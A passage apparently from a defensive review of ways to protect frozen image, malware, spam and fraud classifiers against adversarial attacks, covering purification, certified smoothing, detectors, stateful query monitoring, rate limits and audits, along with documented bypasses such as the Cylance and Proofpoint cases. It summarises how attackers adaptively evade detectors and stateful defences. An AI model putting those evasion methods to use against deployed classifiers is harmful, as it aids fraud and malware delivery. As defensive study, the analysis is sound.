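TARO, from May 2026, denoises the image at several noise levels, combines the results into a target, moves the image towards that target and repeats. On CIFAR-10, the basic version kept 88.3% robust accuracy against an attack that approximated the gradient through this loop, but only 71.1% against AutoAttack with the full gradient. A second version, which also uses a learned model of what attacks look like, kept 87.5% in the full-gradient test and 90.1% against the low-frequency attack, where DiffPure scored zero.

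These are the best results so far for an undefended classifier behind a purifier, and Wesego and Rooshenas designed their attacks more carefully than most of their predecessors. But the full test used only 128 images, and the low-frequency test used batches of 64. The stronger version was trained on examples of attacks, so it may do worse against unfamiliar ones. Only its inventors have tested it, and Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences that had passed their own inventors' tests.

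### Denoised smoothing

Salman and colleagues wanted a guarantee that no later attack could overturn, for a classifier that its owner cannot retrain. They intended it for providers that don't want to maintain a second, robust model and for customers who can only send images to somebody else's service.

One method builds on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the answers. If the most common answer leads by a wide enough margin, no small change can alter the result.

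An ordinary classifier handles noisy images badly, so the votes scatter and the guarantee is worthless. Salman and colleagues therefore placed a denoiser D, a neural network that removes noise, in front of the classifier f. For each input x, the system

1. makes many copies and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value,
2. runs each copy through D and then through f, and
3. returns the category with the most votes.

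Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning category, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The answer is then safe against any change to the image smaller than the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.25 and the winner gets 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

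R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.32 covers a change of 82 levels out of 255 to a single colour value, or about a fifth of a level to each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image. The common limit of 8/255 on every value allows a distance of about 12, so the certificate covers far smaller changes than the attacks on DiffPure used.

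Nobody knows pA exactly, so the system uses the votes to estimate a lower bound. More copies allow a higher bound. If all 100 copies agree, one can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.933, which limits R to 0.375 when σ is 0.25. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the limit rises to about 0.8.

### Training the denoiser, and what it achieved

The denoiser can learn just to restore clean images from noisy ones, which requires no labels or access to the classifier. Salman and colleagues got better results when they trained it further to preserve the classifier's answers. If they couldn't compute gradients through the protected classifier, they used other classifiers as stand-ins. The resulting images had strange artefacts, but the classifier recognised them more reliably. For ImageNet, the first stage took about nine hours on four processors, and the second took another 36 to 42 hours.

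They measured certified accuracy, the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. Unlike robust accuracy, this figure can't fall when someone finds a stronger attack. For a network called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets, the results were:

| Protection | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
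| Noise and voting, no denoiser | 32% (49%) | 4% (12%) | 0% (0%) |
| Denoiser, no access to the model's internals | 48% (69%) | 31% (56%) | 12% (34%) |
| Denoiser, full access | 50% (67%) | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) |
| Classifier retrained on noisy images | 62% (70%) | 52% (70%) | 39% (62%) |

The method worked nearly as well without access to the model's internals, so a vendor's customers could use it too. Retraining the classifier still worked much better, especially at larger radii. Each certificate required running the classifier on about 10,000 noisy copies of the input.

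Salman and colleagues then protected four commercial services: Azure, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition and Clarifai. They sent each service 100 noisy copies of each of 100 ImageNet photographs and took the top label as the service's answer. On all four, adding a denoiser certified more photographs than noise and voting alone, and the denoisers trained with stand-in classifiers generally did best. On Azure, using 1,000 copies per photograph certified more photographs than using 100, but they used only 100 on the other services to save money.

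A customer who pays per image would pay 100 times as much for each answer, or 10,000 times as much for certificates like those in the ImageNet tests. The protection also covers only inputs that pass through the customer's own wrapper.

### A ready-made denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model and trained nothing at all. The method takes fewer than 15 lines of code. It finds the step of the diffusion process whose noise matches σ, using

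σ² = (1 − α)/α,

multiplies the noisy image by √α, and asks the diffusion model for its best guess at the clean image. Unlike DiffPure, it does this in a single pass. Repeated denoising gave sharper pictures, but the diffusion model invented details and sometimes turned the object into something else.

On ImageNet, this method certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 33% for the earlier denoiser. Accuracy on unaltered images was 82.8%, down from 88.6% for the classifier alone. Part of the gain came from a much stronger classifier, which an owner with an old frozen model wouldn't have. The method certified 54.3% of images at a radius of 1 but only 13.1% at a radius of 3, which was worse than the best specially trained models.

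Delay is the main obstacle. Denoising and classifying an ImageNet image took 1.5 seconds on an A100, so the 10,000 copies used for one certificate would take about four hours. The CIFAR-10 version processed 825 of its smaller images a second, so even 100,000 copies would take about two minutes. For everyday use, an owner could classify about ten copies and take a vote, but that is too few for a useful certificate.

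Kassis and colleagues dismiss certificates of this kind because they require too much computation and are too narrow, since an attacker can make an unnoticeable change that exceeds the certified radius. The objection is fair for a busy photo filter. A bank that checks a few hundred scanned documents a day could handle the computation, and might value a guarantee against tiny changes as long as it had other protection against larger ones.

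### Malware, fraud and spam

A photograph of a ship stays recognisable under slight noise, but randomly changing a program's bytes may leave something that is no longer a program. The cleaned copy goes only to the detector, so it doesn't have to run, but it must keep the evidence the detector uses. In the PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues, attackers added five to ten whole keywords. Noise strong enough to hide changes that large would also blur the keyword counts that separate malicious files from harmless ones.

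Fraud data have similar problems. A transaction record includes a country and a type of merchant, and there is nothing halfway between two countries. Small differences in numbers can also matter. If a bank checks payments above €10,000, a run of payments of €9,990 may be the pattern the fraud model detects, and a cleaner that rounds them to €10,000 would hide it. Salman and colleagues note that smoothing also works with other kinds of noise, for other measures of distance, but an owner would still have to find a kind of noise that preserves the meaning of a transaction and train a denoiser for it.

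Gaussian noise and voting give a linear classifier no extra protection. In the two-word spam filter, noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, so the majority always matches the filter's original answer. The message with four sales words and one office word has a score of 4. Whatever the value of σ, its certified radius is its distance from the decision boundary, 4/√5, or about 1.8. The spammer's three misspellings move the message by a distance of 3, so it still reaches the inbox.

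Cleaning that uses knowledge of the subject can do more. A spelling corrector that turns "che4p" back into "cheap" would restore the message's original score of 4, and the filter would block it again. But a spammer who knows about the corrector can switch to a synonym that the filter hasn't learned. The corrector also can't undo padding with office words, because words like "meeting" are already spelled correctly.

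## Can monitoring and limits on use make up for a weak model?

Monitoring and limits on use can make a weak model harder to attack and reduce what attackers gain by fooling it, but they don't make the model itself robust. They don't change the model or its training data, so an owner can add them to a frozen model. Many also work for a company that rents its model.

Detectors that check each input separately for signs of attack have mostly failed against attackers who know about them. Defences that look for a series of similar queries did much better at first, but later attacks got past them too. Measures such as a second proof of identity depend less on the model, because an attacker who fools the model still has to get past them. Researchers have tested these measures much less.

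### Detecting a single attacked input

A detector tries to tell attacked inputs from ordinary ones, so that the owner can reject the attacked ones or send them to a person. *VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) relies on the fact that compression often removes the small, calculated changes an attacker makes. It runs each image through the classifier twice, once as it arrived and once after light JPEG compression, and flags the image if the two sets of probabilities differ too much. Images that pass keep the model's original answer, whereas a cleaner alters every input before the model classifies it.

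On MNIST, VisionGuard ranked a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one 57% to 96% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%. The attackers in these tests mostly didn't know about the detector.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against attackers who knew about the detector. Some detectors were neural networks trained to recognise attacked images, and others looked for unusual statistical patterns. The attackers treated the classifier and the detector as one system and searched for an input that got past both. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST.

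One of the neural networks flagged 98% of attacked digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An informed attacker got past it every time, with changes only about 10% larger than the unaware attacker's. On CIFAR-10, even against unaware attackers, detectors of this kind could catch 70% of the attacked images only by also flagging 40% of the ordinary ones.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt detectors that seem to work very well. A detector is robust at distance ε if it classifies the original input x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version of x within ε. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector could build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2. Given an input x̂ that an attacker has changed by up to ε/2, the classifier works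 like this:

1. If the detector accepts x̂, return the category it gives.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that it accepts, and return that input's category.

The search can always succeed, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any other input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and because the detector accepted it, its category must be correct. A spam detector that withstands six changed words could therefore be used to build a spam filter that withstands three.

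With a neural network, the search would take far too long, so this isn't a practical way to build a classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether published results are plausible. For 12 of 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier much more robust than any known one. In one case, the implied classifier would have kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that left the best real classifier with 30%. Perhaps a very slow classifier could be that robust, but nobody knows how to build one. Most of the 14 detectors had never been tested against an adaptive attack.

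Letting a model reject inputs helps somewhat. In tests with provable guarantees, a classifier kept 39% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255, and a detector kept 37% against changes of up to 8/255. An owner can expect a good detector to withstand changes about twice as large as a good robust classifier can, and should ask any vendor who promises more for strong evidence.

### Why most alarms are false

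Even a good detector can be hard to use when attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives one million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. The detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs. Each day it raises 95 real alerts and about 9,999 false ones (0.01 × 999,900), so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

At two minutes per alert, reviewing one day's alerts would take about 336 hours. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alerts to be real. At the 40% false alarm rate Carlini and Wagner measured, analysts would face about 400,000 false alerts a day.

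Automatically rejecting every flagged input would save the analysts' time but turn away 9,999 ordinary users a day. A milder response, such as asking for a code sent to the user's phone, makes false alarms easier to tolerate.

A detector can also make a system less accurate, as Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues show in *Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics*, a 2019 paper from the security company Symantec. Their simplified model was right 93% of the time. Adding a detector that reversed the model's decision on every suspected attack lowered accuracy to 79%. The detector reacted to scores near the decision boundary, where the model makes most of its mistakes. But in normal traffic, the model is still right more often than wrong there, so reversing its decisions adds more errors than it corrects.

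### Correcting scores during a campaign

Reversing some of the model's decisions can become worthwhile during a large attack. Echauz and colleagues propose leaving the model unchanged in normal times and adding a small correction to its scores during an attack campaign.

For example, suppose spammers pad their messages with so many office words that the spam filter scores them between −8 and −6. On a normal day, this range contains 1,000 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages. The spammers add 3,000 more, so about 75% of the messages in the range are now spam (3,010 of 4,010). The owner can block this range and still let through mail that scores between −6 and 0. Lowering the threshold to −8 would block that mail too.

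In general, the correction replaces each score s with

P(spam | s) = p(s | spam)·P(spam) / [p(s | spam)·P(spam) + p(s | legitimate)·P(legitimate)],

where p(s | spam) and p(s | legitimate) describe how common the score currently is in each category. The owner removes the correction when the campaign ends. In the example, the 1,000 legitimate messages in the blocked range are the price of stopping the spam.

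Echauz and colleagues tested this correction on handwritten digits and on a malware detector for a device that scans USB drives in industrial plants. They used 4,000 test files and created another 1,036 that the detector misclassified with high confidence. The correction restored only part of the performance the detector had lost. They didn't test it against an attacker who notices the correction and aims for a different range of scores.

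The owner needs true labels for recent inputs to estimate the two distributions. In computer security, labels can arrive within a second or take days. Without them, the owner can watch for an unusual number of scores near the threshold, but an attacker who pushes scores well past it will avoid notice. A single fraud, even a valuable one, also changes the distribution too little to be noticed.

### Spotting the search for a weakness

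An attacker who can only query a model usually starts with one input and sends hundreds or thousands of slight variations of it. Each may look harmless on its own, but the series is easy to spot. A stateful defence stores earlier queries and compares new ones with them.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a defence that compares the queries from each account and bans the account if they are too similar. Attackers can get around this by opening more accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who switched accounts after every ban and got answers to 322 of 328 queries.

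Their own defence, Blacklight, compares each query with those from all accounts:

1. It rounds the pixel values, so that very small changes disappear.
2. It slides a window along the image, typically 20 values wide, and turns the contents at each position into a hash, a code that changes completely if any value in the window changes. A secret number goes into each hash, so attackers can't compute the hashes themselves.
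3. It keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It rejects the query if more than 25 of them match those of an earlier query.

Changing a few pixels affects only the windows that contain them, so two versions of the same image usually have most of their fingerprint in common.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, usually within ten queries. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, although most had worked well without Blacklight. Storing one million fingerprints takes about 2 GB, and checking a small image against them took 4 to 8 milliseconds. An initial version for text also stopped all three attacks it was tested against.

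False alarms were fairly rare. Blacklight flagged 0.37% of one million ordinary ImageNet photographs. At one million queries a day, that would be about 3,700 rejections, but each affected user would lose only one answer and keep their account. The rate rose to 1.74% for frames from videos of faces, even after Li and colleagues removed identical frames. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also raises concern about false alarms on stills from security cameras. The rate could be higher still for ordinary email, because thousands of people may receive almost identical copies of a newsletter.

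Stateful defences also miss attackers who don't send similar queries, such as the one in the PDF experiment who needed verdicts on only 100 different files to train a substitute model. For such attacks, Li and colleagues suggest combining Blacklight with a form of adversarial training, but the owner of a frozen model can't do that.

### Attacks that adapt to stateful defences

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found that a defence's rejections can help the attacker, because each one reveals something about how similar two queries may be. The researchers adjusted six existing attacks to use this information and tested them on Blacklight and three other defences, including one for malware in industrial equipment. The best adjusted attacks succeeded almost every time on several datasets, where earlier attacks had almost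 always failed against the strongest defence. Various changes to the defences didn't help much.

An owner could return a false answer to a flagged query instead of openly rejecting it. Li and colleagues decided against this, partly because it takes more computation and the owner has to avoid accidentally giving the attacker a correct answer. Ordinary users whose queries set off a false alarm would also get wrong answers without knowing it.

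A stricter similarity threshold catches more attacks but blocks more ordinary users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of stateful defences can detect, and analyses the trade-off between detection and false alarms.

The 2026 paper on soft labels adds another warning sign, an account that sends many inputs close to the decision boundary, where the model's two highest probabilities are almost equal. Many attacks send such inputs. But this check counts queries per account, so an attacker with enough accounts may again avoid it.

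Stateful defences still stop attackers who use standard tools without adapting them. An owner who already keeps a log of queries can also use it to investigate after an attack, whether or not the defence detected the attack.

### Limiting what the attacker learns

Many systems return a score or probability along with their answer, and attackers can use it to see whether a small change helped. Returning only the answer, or rounding the score, removes some of this information. Li and colleagues' tests of undefended classifiers suggest how much difference this makes:

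| Attack | What the attacker sees | CIFAR-10: success, average queries | ImageNet: success, average queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | Scores | 100%, 12,621 | 99%, 11,201 |
| NES | Answer only | 89%, 67,126 | 20%, 63,492 |
| QEBA | Answer only | 99%, 1,009 | 100%, 10,293 |
| SurFree | Answer only | 100%, 1,396 | 100%, 8,783 |

Hiding the classifier's scores made the NES attack much slower and, on ImageNet, much less successful. But QEBA and SurFree, two newer attacks, needed fewer queries without scores than NES did with them. The comparison is rough because NES uses a different measure of how much the input is changed. Still, an owner can't rely on hiding scores alone.

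If customers need the scores, the owner can alter them slightly to mislead an attacker's search. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen et al., 2022) reports that this method kept 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack with 2,500 queries per image, compared with 67.4% for adversarial training. Altering the scores would not hinder an attacker who uses only the predicted labels.

Adding random noise to each query also makes the attacker's measurements less reliable. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) found in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that the protection depends on how large the owner's noise is compared with the changes the attacker tries. Too much noise makes the model less accurate for everyone.

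Rate limits are useful only if accounts are hard to obtain. At 100 queries a day, a QEBA attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier would take 11 days with one account, but only one day with 11 accounts. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) therefore recommends barriers such as credit card registration, which should be harder or riskier to get around than the model itself. It also suggests checking whether queries make sense for the customer. For example, a translation service user who appears to live in France but translates between many languages other than French may be trying to copy the model.

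MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures, also recommends limiting queries and returning less detailed outputs. Both usually take little work to add, so most owners have reason to use them even though a determined attacker can get past them.

### Different models for different customers

An attacker who buys a copy of a malware detector can keep altering a malicious file until the detector misses it, then use that file against every customer with the same detector. In *Defeating Machine Learning*, a 2015 talk for a security vendor, Klein and Peters proposed giving each customer a slightly different model.

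In one experiment, ten detectors were each trained on the vendor's 40,000 files plus a different set of 1,000 harmless files from the customer's own systems. On average, the ten were about as accurate as the original, but any two shared only about 46% of their mistakes. A file that fools one detector may therefore fail against another. However, these were mostly ordinary mistakes, and a file designed to fool several detectors at once might work more widely. Each customer also needs a separately trained model, so this approach is possible for a fixed learner but not for a frozen model.

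Raff and colleagues also recommend retraining regularly so that attacks stop working sooner. This has the same restriction.

### Added rules and a second model

A hand-written rule can stop an attack that the model misses, as long as it checks something the attacker can't easily change. A fraudster can split a payment into ordinary-looking amounts, but can't make a new recipient look like one the customer has paid for years. A bank could therefore delay the first payment to any new recipient, even if its fraud model rates the payment as low-risk.

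Rules can also create new weaknesses. Raff and colleagues describe how Cylance, an antivirus product, used a list of trusted files to reduce false alarms. Researchers worked out what was on the list and added matching text to malware, which the product then judged harmless. A rule that can only block or delay something is safer than one that can override an alarm.

The owner can also add a second model. If each model misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But if the same attacks fool both models, 10% still get through. The second model should therefore use different information from the first. For example, a second spam filter could look at links and the sender's history instead of words.

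The second model is also more useful if outsiders can't see its verdicts. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, argue that a classifier that uses every available feature lets attackers learn exactly what harmless inputs look like. They propose hiding the importance of some features so that the owner can still recognise attacks and recover from them. In the spam example, a sudden rise in messages that pass the word filter but have suspicious links would reveal a campaign, even if the second filter never blocked anything.

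Attackers may still find out what the second model checks, particularly if it blocks their messages. Sethi and colleagues acknowledge the standard security principle that a defence shouldn't depend too much on secrecy.

### People and proof of identity

People can check cases where a mistake would be expensive. In the earlier example, a team that reviews 200 random alerts a day would find about two attacks. It would probably prevent more losses by reviewing the largest payments first.

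A reviewer can label an image correctly without noticing the attack, because a slightly altered photo of a ship still looks like a ship. With malware, nobody can judge most programs by looking at them. A reviewer would have to run the file in a sandbox, and some malware does nothing harmful when it detects one.

A simpler way to attack a face matcher is to hold up a photo, wear a mask or play a video of someone else. The matcher may correctly recognise the person shown, even though that person isn't there. Presentation-attack detection checks for signs of a live face, such as depth, skin texture or a response to instructions. An owner can place it in front of an existing matcher without changing the matcher.

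Raff and colleagues cite a case in which criminals in China stole people's photos and used deepfakes to imitate a live person's responses to a government tax system. They obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Some attackers bypass the camera and feed fake video directly into the software, so the owner also has to check where the video comes from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology added controls against deepfakes and this kind of injection when it revised its digital identity guidelines in 2025.

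Presentation-attack detection is usually a classifier too, with its own mistakes and weaknesses. If it wrongly rejects 1% of 10,000 honest applicants, 100 people need another way to prove who they are. For the tax system, Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints. They prefer in-person registration and a cryptographic key that the applicant uses to sign later requests, so that someone who fools the face matcher would still need the key.

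Raff and colleagues also recommend that face recognition services return only "match" or "no match". An agency that rents a face matcher can ask for a key or an in-person visit without the vendor's help, but may need the vendor to change what the service returns.

### Random audits

Few companies monitor their models for attacks, so most have little idea how many they miss. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's answers against carefully verified labels. This gives a probable upper limit on the share of inputs that are attacks.

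Suppose auditors check 3,000 random inputs and find no attacks. If the true share of attacks is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The owner can therefore be 95% confident that attacks make up no more than about 0.1% of inputs. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of audits.

For a system with one million inputs a day, 0.1% is still 1,000 attacks a day. If there were 100 a day, as in the earlier example, the auditors would have a 74% chance of finding none in their sample. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 audits, or 1,000 hours of work at two minutes each.

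The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only half, the upper limit doubles to about 0.2%. Auditors who check malicious PDFs by glancing at the text might recognise almost none of them, which would make the limit nearly meaningless. The limit also applies only to the period the sample came from, so a campaign that starts the next day could exceed it.

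Audits have an advantage over detectors because auditors don't need to know in advance what an attack looks like, as long as they can establish the correct answer. Audits also supply some of the true labels that an owner needs to correct scores during a campaign. To look for evasion, auditors should sample from the inputs that the model accepted, because those include the successful attacks.

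## How likely is an attack on a deployed classifier?

Criminals have repeatedly got past face recognition systems, but there is little public evidence that anyone has profited from attacking a deployed classifier with adversarial examples computed by an algorithm such as PGD. Such attacks may be more common than they appear, because few companies look for them. They are also likely to become cheaper, since AI agents can now do some of the work.

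The evidence includes demonstrations by researchers, crimes, and at least one case in which nobody knows what the attacker wanted.

### Two demonstrations by researchers

Two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber published the Cylance bypass in July 2019. They got malware past the antivirus product by adding text from a trusted program to the malware. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked on all the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. The researchers took about a week to analyse the product, develop the bypass and write it up.

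SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports Cylance's reply that the bypass affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The bypass worked half the time in Cylance's tests and about 85% of the time in the researchers' tests, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability-reporting centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The notice concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. None of these reports mentions a victim, although Skylight published the bypass without giving Cylance time to prepare a patch.

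Cylance began sending out a patch three days later. It added checks for tampering to the part of the product that reads each file, adjusted the model to detect when a few features counted for too much, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. One of the Skylight researchers thought a full solution would require choosing new features, retraining the model and validating it rigorously. In its notice, CERT said it expected the remaining features to leave attackers plenty of ways to evade the model, and advised customers to add other layers of detection, for example on their mail servers. Cylance could at least change its own model and send the new version to every customer, whereas a customer that had found the weakness first could only have added protection around the product.

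The other demonstration targeted a spam filter from the email security company Proofpoint. The filter wrote its scores into email headers, the technical information that travels with each message. Researchers could collect these scores, use them to train a copy of the model, and learn from the copy how to write emails that scored well. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the entry for this weakness in a public list of software vulnerabilities, covers versions up to 8 September 2019.

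Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity at 3.7 out of 10. It points out that the copied score was an intermediate one that the product didn't use directly to block spam. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers used a second, newer engine that adapted to each recipient. The company recommended a setting that stops mail servers from returning scores to senders in bounce messages, and said customers could also leave the scores out of headers. It announced no replacement for the model, and its severity rating lists the remedy as a temporary fix. Proofpoint had an interest in a low rating, but its argument is reasonable because an attacker who fools one engine may still fail against the others.

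### Fraud against face recognition

The best-documented crime is the Chinese tax fraud in which a gang got through a government identity check. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that Shanghai prosecutors charged two people who had been operating since 2018. The gang bought stolen high-definition photos on the black market, turned them into videos of moving faces and sent the system these videos instead of live pictures. Its shell company then issued fake tax invoices.

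These invoices had a face value of 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. Raff and colleagues say the criminals obtained a similar sum, but the newspaper reports the figure only as the value of the invoices. It is unclear how much the gang made, how much the state lost, or what the tax authority changed afterwards.

An adversarially trained face matcher would probably have accepted the videos too, since each one showed the person whose identity the gang was using. The weakness was in the check that a live person was in front of the camera, so replacing the matcher alone wouldn't have fixed it.

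Similar crimes have continued. The two cases below come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) database of AI incidents, which uses AI-generated summaries of news reports, so their details are less certain than those from prosecutors. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan, or about 700 yuan per account, and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) reports that police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 fake face videos for registering accounts and running scams.

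SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that police in Spain arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in video identity checks to obtain digital certificates. His face-changing software briefly failed and showed his real face to the camera. It isn't clear whether he was trying to deceive a classifier, a human reviewer or both.

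OECD's *AI Deepfake Fraud and Military Facial Recognition Payment Risks in China* (2022) describes a Chinese military unit that stopped using face recognition payments, partly because it feared the payments could expose its operations.

### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in samples of one ransomware family among the public submissions to VirusTotal. Someone had used a program that rewrites code to turn one original file into many variants, then uploaded them within a short time. The variants all had the same compile time, and many didn't run.

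Several antivirus vendors nevertheless began to classify the variants as ransomware. MITRE added a VirusTotal case study to its ATLAS catalogue, stating that the files had poisoned the data that models use to recognise this family. AVID also lists the case as poisoning.

The case shows that a stranger could get misleading files into a shared source of training data and that vendors accepted them, but not that a detector trained on these files then blocked harmless software or missed real ransomware. The uploader may have wanted to poison detectors, or may only have been testing which variants antivirus programs recognised. There is no known loss and no record of an owner having to repair a model.

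### The case that attacks are rare

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need robust models, because attackers usually have easier ways to get what they want. They rate nine combinations of attack and attacker knowledge:

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Extracting the model or its data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
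| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

An "unrealistic" attack is unlikely unless the owner is negligent. An "impractical" attack takes so much inside information that it isn't worth the effort. A "solvable" attack is possible, but existing tools greatly reduce the risk. According to the paper that uses these labels, only black-box and grey-box evasion could justify a robust model.

Raff and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are unlikely because anyone with that much access has better options. A person who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily edit the patient's record. Malware authors can often get past antivirus programs with standard tools that disguise a program's contents, without any machine learning. Raff and colleagues also cite a study of realistic conditions in which at most 33% of grey-box attacks succeeded, compared with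 100% of white-box attacks. They consider poisoning unrealistic because owners can control who labels their data and return to earlier versions, and because an attacker who had to change a lot of data could probably do more harm in other ways.

They also examined eight supposedly real attacks, most of them from MITRE's catalogue. The Chinese tax fraud is the only one in which criminals clearly fooled a classifier for money. Most of the others were researchers' tests, such as a printed patch on a hat that confuses face recognition. Of the rest, one was a badly configured server that exposed a face recognition company's data and code, and another was Google's accusation that Microsoft's Bing had copied its search results, which didn't involve attacking a model.

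In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that resulted from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning model detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, experts had to check 9,000 samples by hand because the model could not classify them confidently. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small set of the others and found techniques that had been around for decades and required no gradients. The paper's website provides screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

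Many systems are also harder to attack than the model inside them. Facebook checks for spam in several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other methods. The first layers stop large-scale attacks, such as those that need many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell what caused a message to fail.

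Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries therefore leaves out the time of skilled people, which is much of what an attack requires. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that the researchers found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

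Network intrusion detectors may be especially unattractive targets for gradient-based attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders normally can't query these detectors or see their weights, and that attackers can't change each feature freely because the features depend on one another. It also argues that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

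### Objections to the sceptical case

Raff and colleagues base their ratings on their own judgement, as they state above their table, and not on counts of attacks. One of their own cases, the Cylance bypass, fits the ratings badly. They class it as white-box evasion, which they call impractical, but two people managed it in a week. They explain that it was possible because antivirus companies sell their products to home users, so anyone can get a copy and study it. For this case, they even call robust machine learning one of the only viable remedies. White-box attacks may be impractical against a bank's internal model, but not against software that the public can download.

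The low success rate for grey-box attacks doesn't apply everywhere either. In the PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues, grey-box attacks worked almost as well as white-box ones.

The phishing data are limited in a different way, because they contain only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A skilled attacker would keep changing a page until the detector was confident that it was harmless, and such a page wouldn't be among the 9,000. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

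Whether attackers use gradients may not matter much to a classifier's owner, because a phishing page that gets through with a decades-old trick does the same damage as one designed by an algorithm. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one, without computing gradients. Evidence that criminals don't use gradients is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is safe.

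The public record is also thin because few companies monitor their models for attacks, and those that discover one may not publish it. People also disagree about what to record. The Skylight researchers didn't consider their bypass a software vulnerability, and the CERT notice lists no CVE number for it, but the Proofpoint weakness has one. A count of CVE entries would therefore include the Proofpoint weakness, which its vendor rated as minor, and leave out the Skylight bypass, which worked on about 85% of the malware tested. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring and Householder, 2021) considers what would happen if flaws in models and learning algorithms received CVE numbers like other flaws.

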